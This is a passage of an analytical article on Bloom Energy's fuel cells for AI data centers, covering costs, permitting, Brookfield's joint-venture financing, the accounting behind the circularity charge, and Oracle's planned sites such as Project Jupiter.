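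Most of those data centers will never be built. Developers often request power at several sites and build at only one, because a request costs little compared with a data center. ERCOT has started to sort large customers by how firm their plans are before it studies them. Oncor submitted 45 gigawatts to that process, about a seventh of its queue. ERCOT provisionally counted 24 gigawatts as base load, of which 10 were already connected, and the other 21 as load that had already been studied. Developers keep that status only if an audit in December confirms what they told the utility. Speculative requests still slow down the serious ones, because engineers have to tell them apart.

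In arguing for on-site power, Bloom Energy's annual report cites 2,300 gigawatts of power plants and batteries waiting for grid connections nationwide at the end of 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's more recent count is 2,061 gigawatts. Developers built only 13 percent of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2020. The backlog affects data centers indirectly, because a utility short of generation may be unable to promise them power even where its wires are adequate.

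The federal government has not given data centers a faster process. Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, describes the rules at the end of November as more fragmented than ever.

#### Is 100 gigawatts a reasonable forecast?

The October 2025 release forecast that AI data centers in the United States would need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035. That December, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that all US data centers would need 106 gigawatts by the same year. Since many data centers do ordinary cloud computing, the release's forecast implies somewhat higher total demand than BloombergNEF's.

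The release's figure is not outlandish, though. Gillett cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI and an energy institute that AI computing would use 100 gigawatts worldwide in 2030 if it kept growing at its 2025 rate. If half of that were in the United States, American demand would only have to double in the next five years to reach the release's figure. Both projections depend on AI investment continuing to grow. Oncor's queue is poor evidence that it will, because this one Texas utility has requests for nearly three times the power BloombergNEF expects the whole country to need.

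### The wait for gas turbines

An operator who gives up on the grid would ordinarily buy gas turbines, but the three big manufacturers have large backlogs. Nine days after the Brookfield announcement, GE Vernova (2025) reported that it had 62 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved. By July 2026 the total was 116 gigawatts, up from 100 three months earlier, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026). Jaffe (2026), a writer for the energy training company EUCI, put Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines at 35.

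According to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026), GE Vernova had 122 gigawatts of gas turbines sold but not yet delivered in October and had begun selling production slots for 2032. It shipped 5 gigawatts in the third quarter, and at that rate it needs about six years to deliver what it has already sold. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected the average price per kilowatt to be about 50 percent higher on 2026 orders than on 2025 orders.

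The rush may be easing a little. GE Vernova signed 11 gigawatts of orders and reservations in the third quarter, down from 20 in the second, and Strazik acknowledged the slowdown (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). But the company still sold more than twice what it shipped. About 80 percent of its gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers, so even a sharp fall in data center orders would not clear the queue quickly.

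A 100-megawatt data center would have a shorter wait than these backlogs suggest, however. The largest turbines produce several hundred megawatts each, and a site of this size would use smaller turbines or reciprocating engines, which work like a truck's engine and usually arrive sooner. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI used truck-mounted turbines to power its Memphis data center within months. The emissions caused a public outcry, which Sridhar uses as an argument for fuel cells (Blum, 2025, *Bloom Energy’s stock is up 1,000% in a year*).

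Bloom has delivered quickly so far. Sridhar told investors that the company had powered an Oracle site in less than two months and had the first power ready for the cloud company Nebius about five months after signing. First power can be much less than full power, so these times cannot be compared directly with the time it takes to complete a large plant.

### What each option costs

Independent analysts disagree somewhat about how expensive fuel cells are. Thomas considers them relatively costly, but Marina Domingues of the research firm Rystad Energy told Blum that, with federal tax credits, their electricity costs about the same as power from a combined-cycle plant. Sridhar concedes that fuel cells cost more up front but claims that fuel costs are comparable.

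The table gives a rough comparison before tax credits. The fuel cell capital cost of $5,000 per kilowatt is the ratio implied by Brookfield's first framework, and the other capital costs are round numbers in line with recent US projects. Each cost per kilowatt-hour assumes the owner repays the capital over 20 years at 8 percent interest, pays $4 per million Btu for gas, and runs the equipment at full output all year. It also assumes maintenance costs per kilowatt-hour of 2 cents for fuel cells (including replacement cells), 1.5 cents for engines, 1 cent for small turbines and 0.5 cents for combined-cycle plants. The grid price is roughly what the average US industrial customer paid in 2025. Delivery times for small turbines and engines are estimates and vary considerably by order.

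| Option | Delivery | Capital cost per kW | Cost per kWh | Air permit | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom fuel cells | Months | $5,000 | 10.6 cents | State permit or exemption for most sites | Mostly fans |
| Small gas turbines | One to three years; rentals sooner | $1,500 | 6.6 cents | Major permit unless catalysts cut emissions | Loud without enclosures |
| Gas engines | One to two years | $2,000 | 7.2 cents | Major permit unless catalysts cut emissions | Loud without enclosures and mufflers |
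| Combined-cycle plant | Five years or more on a new order | $2,500 | 5.9 cents | Usually a major permit | Considerable, but easier to keep away from homes |
| Grid connection | Several years; up to 15 with major new lines | Depends on the upgrades | 8 to 9 cents | Only for backup generators | Backup generators and transformers |

Fuel cells cost about 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour than small turbines and about 2 cents more than grid power. Nearly all of the gap comes from capital costs and replacement cells, since fuel cells use less gas than small turbines.

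Spare equipment doesn't change the comparison much. Turbines need proportionally more of it, but each spare kilowatt of fuel cells costs over three times as much. The spare capacity in Panati's slides adds about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for turbines and 0.6 to 1 cent for fuel cells. Low output matters more, because if the fuel cells deliver 84 percent of their rating, as the median California project did, the extra units needed to make up the shortfall add another 1.1 cents in capital cost alone.

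A 30 percent tax credit lowers the cost of the fuel cells' electricity to about 8.9 cents, which is close to the grid price but still well above the cost for the combined-cycle plant in the table. Even if rising turbine prices raise the cost of building such a plant to $3,500 per kilowatt, its electricity costs about 7.1 cents. On these assumptions, Domingues's use of "comparable" looks a bit generous to Bloom, though a lower price for the fuel cells or cheaper service would close the gap.

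### What an earlier opening is worth

A 100-megawatt site running at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a premium of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $35 million a year. On Bloom's October 2026 earnings call, Sridhar cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in saying that a quarter's delay would cost a one-gigawatt data center $10 billion in revenue, or $1 billion per 100 megawatts, according to 董's *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！*, a Chinese-language account of the call. That lost revenue would cover the premium for more than 28 years.

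Huang sells chips and Sridhar sells power, so both benefit if customers believe delay is ruinous. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing. That suggests a figure of roughly $330 million per quarter for each 100 megawatts, a third of Sridhar's.

Revenue also overstates the loss, because a data center that hasn't opened avoids some of its costs. If the operator keeps 30 percent of the Oracle-style revenue after those costs, a quarter's delay costs it about $100 million, a tenth of what Sridhar claimed. The loss could be smaller still if customers wait and the operator earns the same money later, or larger if the chips are already in the building, losing value.

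The next table shows how much earlier the fuel cells must start for the gain from the earlier start to cover 20 years of extra electricity cost, discounted at 8 percent. The 6-cent column allows for low output and cheaper competing power.

| Value of one quarter | Head start needed at a 4-cent premium | Head start needed at a 6-cent premium |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| $330 million | 3 months | 5 months |
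| $100 million | 10 months | 15 months |

If the alternative is waiting several years for a grid connection, fuel cells pay for themselves even at a tenth of Sridhar's figure. The decision is much closer if the operator can get engines or small turbines. At $100 million a quarter, an operator who could have engines running six months after the fuel cells should probably wait for the engines, as long as regulators and neighbors will accept them. Bloom's advantage therefore depends on slow deliveries from its competitors as well as slow grid connections.

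### Do fuel cells need an air permit?

Under the US Clean Air Act, a new plant needs a major construction permit, the most demanding kind, if it could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant each year. In areas with clean air, the threshold is 250 short tons for most kinds of plant and 100 for some. In the smoggiest areas, such as Los Angeles, it falls to 10 tons for smog-forming pollutants. Regulators in clean-air areas have up to a year to decide on a major permit once the application is complete. State rules for plants below the threshold range from requiring a full permit to exempting them.

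At the emission rates on Bloom's datasheet, a 100-megawatt plant would emit about 1.3 short tons of nitrogen oxides, 5.7 of carbon monoxide and 4.4 of volatile organic compounds a year, which is below the major-source threshold anywhere in the country. A one-gigawatt plant would emit ten times as much, which is below the threshold in clean-air areas but above it in Los Angeles.

By comparison, 100 megawatts of small turbines would emit roughly 390 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at the 25 parts per million given in Panati's slides. Catalytic equipment adds cost but can remove around 90 percent of that, which may let turbines avoid a major permit too.

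Bloom's customers can usually avoid the major permit, and in some states they can avoid an air permit altogether. California, for instance, exempts certified fuel cells from local air permits, and Bloom's current model is certified. Sridhar went further on the October call and said Bloom's system needs no air pollution permit at all, which is not true everywhere. Ohio's environmental agency issued an air permit for the 73 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells that AEP planned for an Amazon data center in Hilliard.

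A site powered by fuel cells may still need an air permit, because diesel backup generators usually require one whatever the main power source is. The operator gets the full permitting benefit only by doing without those generators, as Bloom says its customers can. The site also needs zoning, building, fire and gas connection approvals, which may be easier to get for fuel cells because they are quieter and cleaner than engines. Sridhar told investors that the 2026 energy plan of Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, singled out fuel cells for their low local emissions. That support is useful because Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

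Carbon dioxide emissions have little effect on permitting. A 100-megawatt plant of average efficiency emits about 325,000 tonnes a year, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone cannot trigger a major permit. An operator can therefore get permits quickly and still miss its own climate targets by a wide margin.

### The case against relying on fuel cells

Leaving the grid makes a data center dependent on a gas pipeline. A one-gigawatt site needs about 163 million cubic feet of gas a day, more than many local gas networks can spare. If the site needs a new pipeline, permits and construction can take years, so being able to install fuel cells quickly no longer helps. Sites near large existing pipelines avoid this problem, but other developers want them too.

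Gas supply can also fail. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze wells and cut power to gas equipment as demand was rising. Operators commonly store diesel on site for backup generators, but storing days of natural gas for a large plant is much harder. A site without a grid connection that relies on one pipeline and has no other fuel would have no backup if its gas supply failed, even with spare fuel cells.

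The price of gas is a more manageable risk. A 100-megawatt plant of average efficiency uses about 6.1 trillion Btu of gas a year, so each increase of $1 per million Btu adds about $6.1 million to the annual bill. If the price doubled from $4 to $8, the operator would pay about $24 million more a year. That increase would hurt a factory, but it is less than a month's earnings for an AI data center that makes $100 million a quarter. Turbines and engines also carry this risk, and small turbines carry more because they use more gas.

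The largest financial risk is that the grid connection eventually arrives. On the repayment terms above, the owner of a $500 million plant would still owe about $436 million after five years. If the data center could then buy cheaper power from the grid, someone would still have to make 15 years of payments on a plant whose power costs more. The connection may also come sooner than expected, because a utility can often connect a customer earlier if the customer agrees to use less power at peak times. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers are becoming more willing to be flexible.

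Bloom responds that its equipment can be moved. Its contracts allow it to send units to other projects if one is delayed, and financiers must still take delivery, according to StatementDog's summary of the July earnings call. Blum also notes that owners can relocate fuel cells once grid power becomes available. This is an advantage over a large turbine plant, but the owner would lose much of the money spent on foundations, wiring and gas connections, and would be selling units with worn cells. Relocation also works best when other data centers are short of power. If grid connections became easier everywhere, or AI investment fell, many owners would be looking for new sites at the same time.

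## How the joint ventures buy the fuel cells

When Brookfield finances a plant, a joint venture owns it. Bloom holds a small share of each venture, so most of the loss on an unwanted plant would fall on Brookfield's investors and on lenders. The arrangement lets Bloom collect most of a plant's price around the time it delivers the equipment, while the data center pays over many years. It also meant that in late 2025 Bloom made most of its sales to companies it partly owned, which Hunterbrook calls circular.

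### From investors to the power bill

Bloom and Brookfield set up the ventures in August 2025. The ventures include Bolt US JVCo LLC and ORC HoldCo LLC, according to *Bloom's Big Lie*, a July 2026 investigation by Daldrup, Patel and colleagues for Hunterbrook, a publisher tied to a short seller. Bloom holds 9.9 percent of one venture and 15 percent of another. Brookfield and its AI fund hold the rest.

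A deal starts with a data center operator that wants power by a certain date. The operator can buy the fuel cells outright or pay in what amount to installments, and most choose installments, according to Longport's notes on Bloom's July earnings call, *BE (Trans): Raises FY guidance across the board*. Bloom then brings in a financier such as Brookfield, which buys and owns the equipment and supplies the operator under the original contract.

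Suppose a venture pays Bloom $500 million for a 100-megawatt plant and receives a tax credit worth $150 million. The other $350 million might consist of $210 million in loans and $140 million from the owners. If Bloom owns 10 percent of the venture, it puts in $14 million and receives $500 million, while Brookfield's side puts in $126 million. The tax credit arrives only after the plant starts running, so the venture also needs a short-term loan until then.

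The data center's payments cover maintenance first, then interest and loan repayments, and the owners divide whatever remains. To recover $350 million over 20 years at 8 percent, the venture must collect about $36 million a year on top of the cost of maintenance and gas, or roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour at full output.

The split between loans and owners' money in this example is invented, but Bloom's accounts allow a rough estimate of the real one. Bloom had contributed $36.5 million by the end of 2025. If all the owners contributed in proportion to their shares, the total was between $243 million (if Bloom's share was 15 percent) and $369 million (if it was 9.9 percent). By then the ventures had paid Bloom roughly $660 million to $710 million, depending on how you count equipment that Bloom had delivered but not yet billed. Owners' money therefore covered between a third and a little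 over half of the payments, and lenders presumably supplied most of the rest.

Bloom Energy put its total funding commitment to the ventures at $58.2 million. By the same arithmetic, the owners together had committed $390 million to $590 million, which is far too little to support $5 billion of purchases. They will have to commit more as they approve projects.

### Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund

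Much of Brookfield's share comes from the AI infrastructure fund it launched in November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), which advised Brookfield on the Bloom agreement, describes a strategy of investing in AI factories, power, computing equipment and partnerships with other capital providers. Brookfield named the chipmaker Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, among the fund's first investors.

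The fund's second investment, after Bloom, was Radiant, a cloud computing company that Brookfield formed in February 2026 by merging one of its ventures with the London startup Ori Industries. Radiant will have first claim to capacity at the fund's new sites, which it plans to fill with Nvidia chips. Daldrup and colleagues found no publicly named customers for Radiant and no chief executive.

The fund can therefore own the power plant, the building and the tenant. This makes projects easier to coordinate, since one investor can approve all three parts at once. It also concentrates the risk, because the tenant's revenue, the building's rent and the power plant's income can all fall if demand for AI computing falls.

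At the ratio estimated above, spending the full $25 billion on fuel cells would take $8 billion to $14 billion of the owners' money, though tax credits and more borrowing could lower that amount.

### The 30 percent tax credit

Fuel cell projects that begin construction after December 31, 2025, can earn a federal tax credit of 30 percent of their cost under Section 48E of the tax code. Most power plants must emit no greenhouse gases to qualify, but Congress exempted fuel cells, so those that run on natural gas can claim the credit. If the entire $25 billion went to qualifying equipment, the credits would be worth $7.5 billion and would make the federal government one of the largest contributors to the program.

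The venture owns the plant, so the tax credit belongs to it. Many investors in a fund like Brookfield's, such as pension plans and sovereign wealth funds, owe too little US tax to use the credit themselves. But an owner can generally sell it to a profitable company, usually at a small discount.

Because of its starting date, the new rule excludes plants whose construction began during 2025, though some may qualify under older rules if their owners started work early enough. The ventures' first purchases may therefore have been less profitable for Brookfield than later ones will be.

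Bloom Energy warns that owners can also lose part of the credit if they dispose of a plant within five years. The repayment falls by a fifth of the credit for each full year of operation, so a venture that sold a plant in its third year would owe back 60 percent, or $90 million of a $150 million credit. This weakens Bloom's argument that owners can simply redeploy unwanted fuel cells, because selling them early could be expensive. Owners may be able to move them to another American site without repaying the credit if they keep ownership.

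### Who bears which risk

Bloom's small stake limits what it can lose as an owner, but it carries other risks as the manufacturer and service company.

| Event | Who bears most of the cost | Bloom's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The data center opens late | The venture, which must still take delivery | Payments tied to later milestones |
| The data center stops paying | The venture's owners, then its lenders | Its stake, unpaid bills and future service fees |
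| The cells make too little power or use too much gas | Bloom, through its guarantees | The shortfall multiplied by a rate in the contract |
| Gas prices rise | Usually the data center | Small, unless the cells use more gas than Bloom promised |
| The owner must repay the tax credit | The venture | Its share of the loss |

Besides the $151.9 million in unpaid bills at the end of 2025, Bloom had recorded $51.7 million of revenue from the ventures and other related parties that it could not yet bill. If the ventures had failed then, Bloom would have lost much more from unpaid bills than from its investment in them.

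Bloom's history with earlier financiers suggests it may bear more risk than its contracts require. It once sold fuel cells through six investment companies set up with outside investors. The companies' debts were non-recourse, so lenders could not pursue Bloom if a company failed to pay. But in 2023 Bloom bought out Intel's interest in one company for $6.9 million, repaid that company's remaining debt of $119.0 million including interest, and sold it to a new financier that paid for replacement fuel cells. The old units dated from a program that began in 2015. Bloom wrote down their value by $123.7 million, more than the roughly $102 million it earned on the replacements after direct costs.

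Bloom made a similar deal in December 2024, when it bought back another group of old systems from their financiers and arranged for a new financier to pay for replacements. No lender forced Bloom into either deal, and both produced new sales. But Bloom depends on financiers, so it has good reason not to leave them with equipment that performs badly.

### When Bloom records the sale

Bloom records revenue when control of the equipment passes to the buyer, which can happen before a data center uses any power. Other makers of heavy equipment do this too. Unusually, Bloom owns part of the buyer here, so the accounting depends on whether Bloom also controls the buyer.

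Brookfield controls the ventures, so Bloom uses the equity method. It records only its share of the ventures' profit or loss and does not add their revenue, debts and equipment to its own accounts. Accountants usually apply this method to stakes of 20 to 50 percent, but they also apply it to much smaller stakes in companies organized like partnerships.

Suppose Bloom owns 10 percent of a venture and sells it equipment for 100 that cost Bloom 70. Bloom records the full 100 as revenue but must defer 3 of its 30 profit, because it is in effect selling a tenth of the equipment to itself. It recognizes that 3 as the venture uses up the equipment, at 0.15 a year if the equipment lasts 20 years. The table compares this with the treatment if Bloom controlled the venture.

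| At delivery | Bloom owns 10 percent, without control | Bloom controls the venture |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 0 |
| Cost of the equipment sold | 70 | 0 |
| Profit on the sale | 30 | 0 |
| Profit deferred | 3 | Not applicable |
| Profit recognized now | 27 | 0 |
| Later revenue | None from this sale, apart from service | Electricity payments over many years |

If Bloom had controlled the ventures, the second column would have applied, and its 2025 revenue would have been about $1.16 billion plus whatever the ventures earned from electricity, instead of $2.02 billion. Bloom used the accounting in the second column for some of its earlier investment companies, and it still does for a venture in South Korea that it controls. Daldrup and colleagues note that Deloitte, Bloom's auditor, designated the accounting for the Brookfield ventures a critical audit matter. Auditors use that label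 for items that require especially difficult judgments, and it does not mean Deloitte found an error.

Bloom recorded a loss of $40.4 million from its stakes in the ventures in 2025, but the accounting method makes this less alarming than it looks. If the loss were simply Bloom's share of the ventures' operating losses, the ventures would have lost between $270 million and $410 million in about five months, which is very hard to believe of companies that had barely begun operating.

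Most of the $40.4 million loss is probably deferred profit. A 15 percent owner would defer that amount on $862.1 million of sales if its gross margin were 31 percent, which is close to the 33.4 percent that Bloom Energy (2026) reported for the whole company in the second quarter of 2026. The balance sheet is consistent with this. Bloom listed its investment in the ventures at $10.0 million and deferred profit separately at $13.9 million, for a net of minus $3.9 million, which equals its $36.5 million of contributions less the $40.4 million loss.

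If this reading is right, Bloom deducts the deferral below the revenue and gross profit lines, so both headline figures include the whole sale.

### How many megawatts the money would buy

Bloom does not publish a price list, but its filings document one sale in detail, the 37.1-megawatt replacement in 2023 described above. Bloom recorded $176.2 million for the equipment and $14.8 million for installation, or about $5,150 per kilowatt in total. That is close to the $5,000 per kilowatt implied by the two ceilings of Brookfield's first framework.

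AEP's more recent $2.65 billion order points to a lower price. If the order falls under AEP's 2024 agreement, it covers at most the remaining 900 megawatts, so AEP is paying at least $2,940 per kilowatt.

| Benchmark | Price per kW | Capacity for $5 billion | Capacity for $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 replacement, with installation | $5,150 | 970 MW | 4,860 MW |
| Ceilings of the first Brookfield framework | $5,000 | 1,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
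| 2023 replacement, equipment only | $4,750 | 1,050 MW | 5,260 MW |
| AEP order, lowest possible price | $2,940 | 1,700 MW | 8,490 MW |

The 2023 price was probably high. Bloom's gross margin on that equipment was 57 percent, far above its recent average. The equipment cost Bloom about $2,030 per kilowatt to supply, so a gross margin of one-third would give a price of roughly $3,050, near the AEP figure. A buyer also has to pay for installation, foundations, wiring and gas connections, which may explain much of the difference between $3,000 and $5,000.

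Therefore, $5 billion would probably buy 1 to 1.7 gigawatts and $25 billion would buy 5 to 8.5 gigawatts, with the upper ends likely only if almost all the money goes to equipment. At the same prices, the ventures' 2025 purchases covered 170 to 290 megawatts.

Under the repayment terms used earlier to compare power sources, each $1,000 cut from the installed cost per kilowatt lowers the cost of electricity by about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A price of $3,500 per kilowatt would therefore lower the cost of Bloom's electricity about as much as the tax credit does.

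### Is the growth circular?

In an investigation published on July 8, 2026, Daldrup and colleagues pointed out that the ventures supplied $574 million of Bloom's $778 million in revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 74 percent. In their view, this showed that Brookfield was willing to finance Bloom's production, not that many customers had adopted its fuel cells. They also described a wider loop in which Nvidia invests in Brookfield's fund, the fund's ventures buy Bloom's fuel cells, and the fuel cells wait for data centers whose first tenant is Radiant, a buyer of Nvidia chips.

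Bloom Energy responded the next day in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It called the claims about its results and accounting "false and misleading," stood by its audited statements, and referred investors to its earlier filings. It did not mention the ventures, identify the data centers behind their purchases, or dispute the $574 million, which comes from Bloom's own accounts.

Solar and wind developers commonly use this structure, putting each project into a separate company that buys the equipment and borrows against a long contract to sell the electricity. When a data center's power plant is financed this way, the data center operator can spend its own money on chips and buildings, the manufacturer gets paid early, and investors get steady income. A small stake for the manufacturer can reassure the other owners, because the manufacturer also loses money if the plant performs poorly.

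Whether a sale is troublingly circular depends on where the buyer's money comes from. Bloom did not fund its own sales to the ventures on any large scale. Its contributions came to only about 4 cents for each dollar of its 2025 sales to them, and the ventures paid most of their bills fairly promptly. They bought roughly $288 million of equipment and installation in the third quarter of 2025, and all of Bloom's related parties together owed it only $38.5 million at the end of that quarter, according to Bloom Energy's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025).

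Daldrup and colleagues also object that Bloom booked some revenue more than a year before it could send an invoice. The amount involving related parties was $48.8 million at the end of 2025, or less than 6 percent of the year's sales to the ventures. This amount deserves watching but is too small to account for the company's growth.

Their argument about demand is stronger. A financier can buy equipment before enough data centers are ready to use it, as has happened to Bloom before. Its Korean partner, SK ecoplant, committed to large purchases and later received three extra years to complete them when demand in South Korea stalled, according to the same investigation. Brookfield might also buy ahead of demand with its own money, and Bloom's revenue would look healthy until Brookfield stopped buying.

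#### What happened to sales outside the ventures

Revenue from buyers without ownership ties to Bloom provides a better test of the charge than the ventures' share in one quarter.

| Period | Total revenue ($ million) | From related parties ($ million) | Related-party share | From everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,333.5 | 487.2 | 37% | 846.2 |
| 2024 | 1,473.9 | 338.6 | 23% | 1,135.3 |
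| 2025 | 2,024.0 | 892.0 | 44% | 1,132.0 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 778 | 574 | 74% | 204 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 751 | 373.3 | 50% | 378 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1,065.4 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 1,062.6 |

These figures support Hunterbrook for 2025. Sales to unrelated buyers were flat, so related parties accounted for all of Bloom's growth that year. The comparison slightly favors Bloom, because SK ecoplant stopped counting as a related party in July 2025, after it sold part of its Bloom stake. Any later purchases it made count as sales to unrelated buyers.

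In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, sales to related parties fell almost to zero, yet total revenue reached a record. Bloom sold nearly as much to unrelated buyers in those three months as it had in all of 2025, which shows that it can grow without relying on sales to its own ventures. Bloom published these results on July 28, almost three weeks after the Hunterbrook article appeared, so Daldrup and colleagues could not have considered them.

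IDF, another financier, was one of the new buyers and contributed "meaningfully" to the quarter, according to Longport. Bloom describes IDF as an independent company that pays cash for equipment for specific sites. The customer that signed the power contract appears to be Nebius, though the name is "Nebbia" in Longport's translated notes. Bloom also counts AEP's purchases as revenue from unrelated parties when it delivers them.

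IDF's role does not fully answer Hunterbrook's objection. "Related party" describes ownership ties, but a financier without such ties can also buy fuel cells before a data center needs them. Brookfield itself could buy through companies in which Bloom has no stake, and those purchases might not appear in the related-party column. The second-quarter figures therefore show that Bloom no longer depended on buyers it partly owned, but they are weaker evidence that data centers were using everything it sold.

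For Nebius, at least, there is evidence of a real site in New Jersey, where first power was ready by October. If IDF's second-quarter purchases were for that site, they led to a working plant within months.

One quarter is also a short record, since Bloom told investors that one or two customers can dominate any quarter because large sites take delivery in bursts. Total revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $1,235.8 million, according to Equibles' *BE · Bloom Energy Corp · Documents*, but neither that summary nor 董's account of the October call separates sales to related buyers from sales to unrelated ones. Bloom's finance chief, Simon Edwards, acknowledged on the call that unpaid and unbilled amounts were building up as deliveries grew. That is normal for a fast-growing manufacturer, but it makes the buyers' identity and ability to pay more important.

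Brookfield raised the original $5 billion limit in June, long before it needed to. According to the quarterly figures, the ventures had bought at most about $1.24 billion of equipment and installation by the end of that month, a quarter of the original limit, and almost nothing in the preceding three months. Brookfield may have expected much larger projects, or both companies may have wanted to show customers that financing would be available.

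The wider loop through Nvidia and Radiant is a real concentration of interests, but it does not account for most of Bloom's known sales. Radiant did not exist until February 2026, after the ventures had bought $862 million of equipment and installation. The loop would be a more serious concern if Radiant became the main user of Brookfield's fuel cells and paid for its power with the fund's money instead of revenue from outside customers.

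### Oracle and the share warrants

Bloom's accounts suggest that Oracle was using the ventures' fuel cells. The accounting note *Revenue Recognition* describes the share warrant that Bloom promised Oracle in October 2025 as a payment to a "customer's customer," which means that another company buys the fuel cells from Bloom and supplies Oracle.

That company is very probably a Brookfield venture, though the note does not name it. Bloom says Brookfield buys equipment in exactly this way, and the ventures were Bloom's largest buyers when it began delivering to Oracle. One venture's name, ORC HoldCo, resembles Oracle's stock symbol, ORCL. The phrase alone would be weak evidence, because Bloom recorded a $9.6 million payment to a customer's customer in 2024, before the Brookfield ventures existed.

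The accounts also show that Bloom was filling orders for Oracle. Bloom estimated the warrant's value at $55.9 million at the end of 2025 and had deducted $15.9 million of that from revenue, in proportion to the work it had completed. It had therefore completed about 28 percent of the product and installation work in the orders Oracle had signed by then. This is good evidence that the ventures were buying at least some of the fuel cells for an outside user, although Bloom does not say how much of their $862.1 million in purchases was for Oracle.

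The warrant lets Oracle buy 3,531,073 Bloom shares at $113.28 each, or $400 million in total, and expires after six months. Bloom issued it in April 2026, according to Daldrup and colleagues, and Oracle could use it immediately. Four days later, Oracle announced that it was expanding its plans with Bloom to as much as 2.8 gigawatts, of which 1.2 gigawatts were under contract, and Bloom's shares rose sharply.

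The companies had agreed on the warrant's exercise price the previous October, so Bloom did not set it with the April announcement in mind. But the terms gave Oracle a direct financial interest in good news about Bloom before the warrant expired. At the $300 share price that Daldrup and colleagues used in July, Oracle could have gained about $659 million by exercising the warrant. That equals a discount of 11 to 19 percent on 1.2 gigawatts of fuel cells at the prices estimated above. Bloom's other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution.

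## Which data centers are to get the power

By the end of 2025, Brookfield's ventures had bought an estimated 170 to 290 megawatts of fuel cells, but neither Brookfield nor Bloom appears to have named a data center that uses them. Some of the fuel cells probably went to Oracle. Other named customers, such as AEP and the cloud company Nebius, get theirs without Brookfield. The largest project, an Oracle campus in New Mexico that would use up to 2.45 gigawatts, still had no air permit or gas pipeline in November 2026.

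### The European site and Radiant

Brookfield and Bloom promised in October 2025 to announce a European site before the end of that year. In July 2026, Daldrup and colleagues found no sign that they had done so, and neither company appears to have named the site since. Its customer, size, permits and gas supply are therefore unknown. France or Sweden is a reasonable guess, because Brookfield announced large AI data center programs in both countries in the first half of 2025.

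Fuel cells may also be harder to justify in Europe. Gas there has usually cost at least twice as much as in the United States in recent years, and the 30 percent US tax credit doesn't apply. Gas for an average Energy Server costs about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour at $10 per million Btu, compared with 2.8 cents at $4. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare power sources, the total cost is nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 9 cents for a US plant that gets the credit. A developer facing a long wait for a grid connection might still pay that.

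Radiant, Brookfield's own cloud company, is the designated anchor tenant of the partnership's unbuilt AI project, according to Daldrup and colleagues. A cloud company fills a building with chips and rents out their computing power. An anchor tenant commits to much of the space early, often before construction starts. Lenders usually take that commitment as evidence that someone outside the project wants the building.

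Radiant's commitment is weaker evidence, because Brookfield would be on both sides of the lease. Radiant can pay its rent and power bills over the long run only if it finds outside customers, and it had publicly named none by July. But the arrangement lets Brookfield start a site without waiting for a hyperscaler to sign, which may save months.

### Oracle's sites

Oracle's first Bloom project was in Utah. The companies announced their work together in July 2025, and Sridhar said on the October 2026 earnings call that Bloom had powered the Utah site in less than two months. The account of the call doesn't give the site's megawatts, permit details or gas supplier. The speed is less impressive if Bloom delivered only a few megawatts.

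The ventures bought about $288 million of equipment and installation in the third quarter of 2025, when the Utah deliveries should have taken place. At the prices estimated earlier, that pays for 56 to 98 megawatts, a rough upper estimate of what Utah received that quarter. The site may have received much less, and Oracle may have received more units there later. Brookfield probably financed the site, since Bloom's accounts treat Oracle as the customer of another buyer, but neither company has confirmed this.

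Oracle (2026) announced on April 27, 2026, that Project Jupiter, a data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would use up to 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom fuel cells. Two weeks earlier, Oracle had expanded its plans with Bloom to as much as 2.8 gigawatts. If Jupiter uses its full 2.45 gigawatts, at most 350 megawatts will remain for other Oracle sites. Only 1.2 gigawatts of the total were under contract in April, so at least 1.25 gigawatts of Jupiter's planned capacity had no contract at that time.

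#### Project Jupiter

Jupiter is under construction near Santa Teresa, close to the Mexican border. Its developers include BorderPlex Digital Assets and Yucca Growth Infrastructure. Oracle is the tenant, and OpenAI is to use the computing capacity. The fuel cells replace an earlier plan for gas turbines and diesel generators. They would supply a microgrid that is not connected to an existing grid, according to News From The States. The microgrid would need more than 7,500 Energy Servers.

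The buyer of the Jupiter fuel cells has not been disclosed. Oracle executive Pitcock (2026) wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Fuel Cells and Toxic Chemicals* that the new plan ensures Oracle pays for the project's energy. Oracle could do so by paying for electricity from fuel cells that Brookfield owns. Brookfield enlarged its framework to $25 billion two months after the Jupiter announcement. At $3,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt, the Jupiter plant would cost $7 billion to $12 billion. The timing and the sums are consistent with Brookfield being the buyer, but they don't show that it is.

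#### The air permit

Jupiter's developers had already spent months trying to get an air pollution permit when Sridhar claimed in October 2026 that Bloom's system doesn't need one.

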